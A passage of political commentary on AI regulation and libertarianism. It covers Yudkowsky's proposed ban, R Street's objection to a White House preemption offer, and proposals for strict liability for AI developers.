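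The safety camp has moved further from libertarianism, though fewer of its members held libertarian views to begin with. Yudkowsky defends his proposed ban as a narrow exception to a general rule of leaving people alone. Many politicians who now support restrictions don't accept that rule. They also want to protect jobs from automation or decide what chatbots may tell teenagers. Money from Anthropic's staff has helped elect some of them.

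The older position survives mostly in free-market institutes. When the White House offered online-safety laws in exchange for preemption, R Street called it "a bad deal", arguing that the safety laws were unconstitutional and would invade people's privacy. A libertarian who cared only about AI companies could have accepted the offer.

Hashim thinks Democrats might also consider strict liability for AI developers, as Hanson did in 2023. They would probably add it to official approval, whereas More had hoped it would replace approval.
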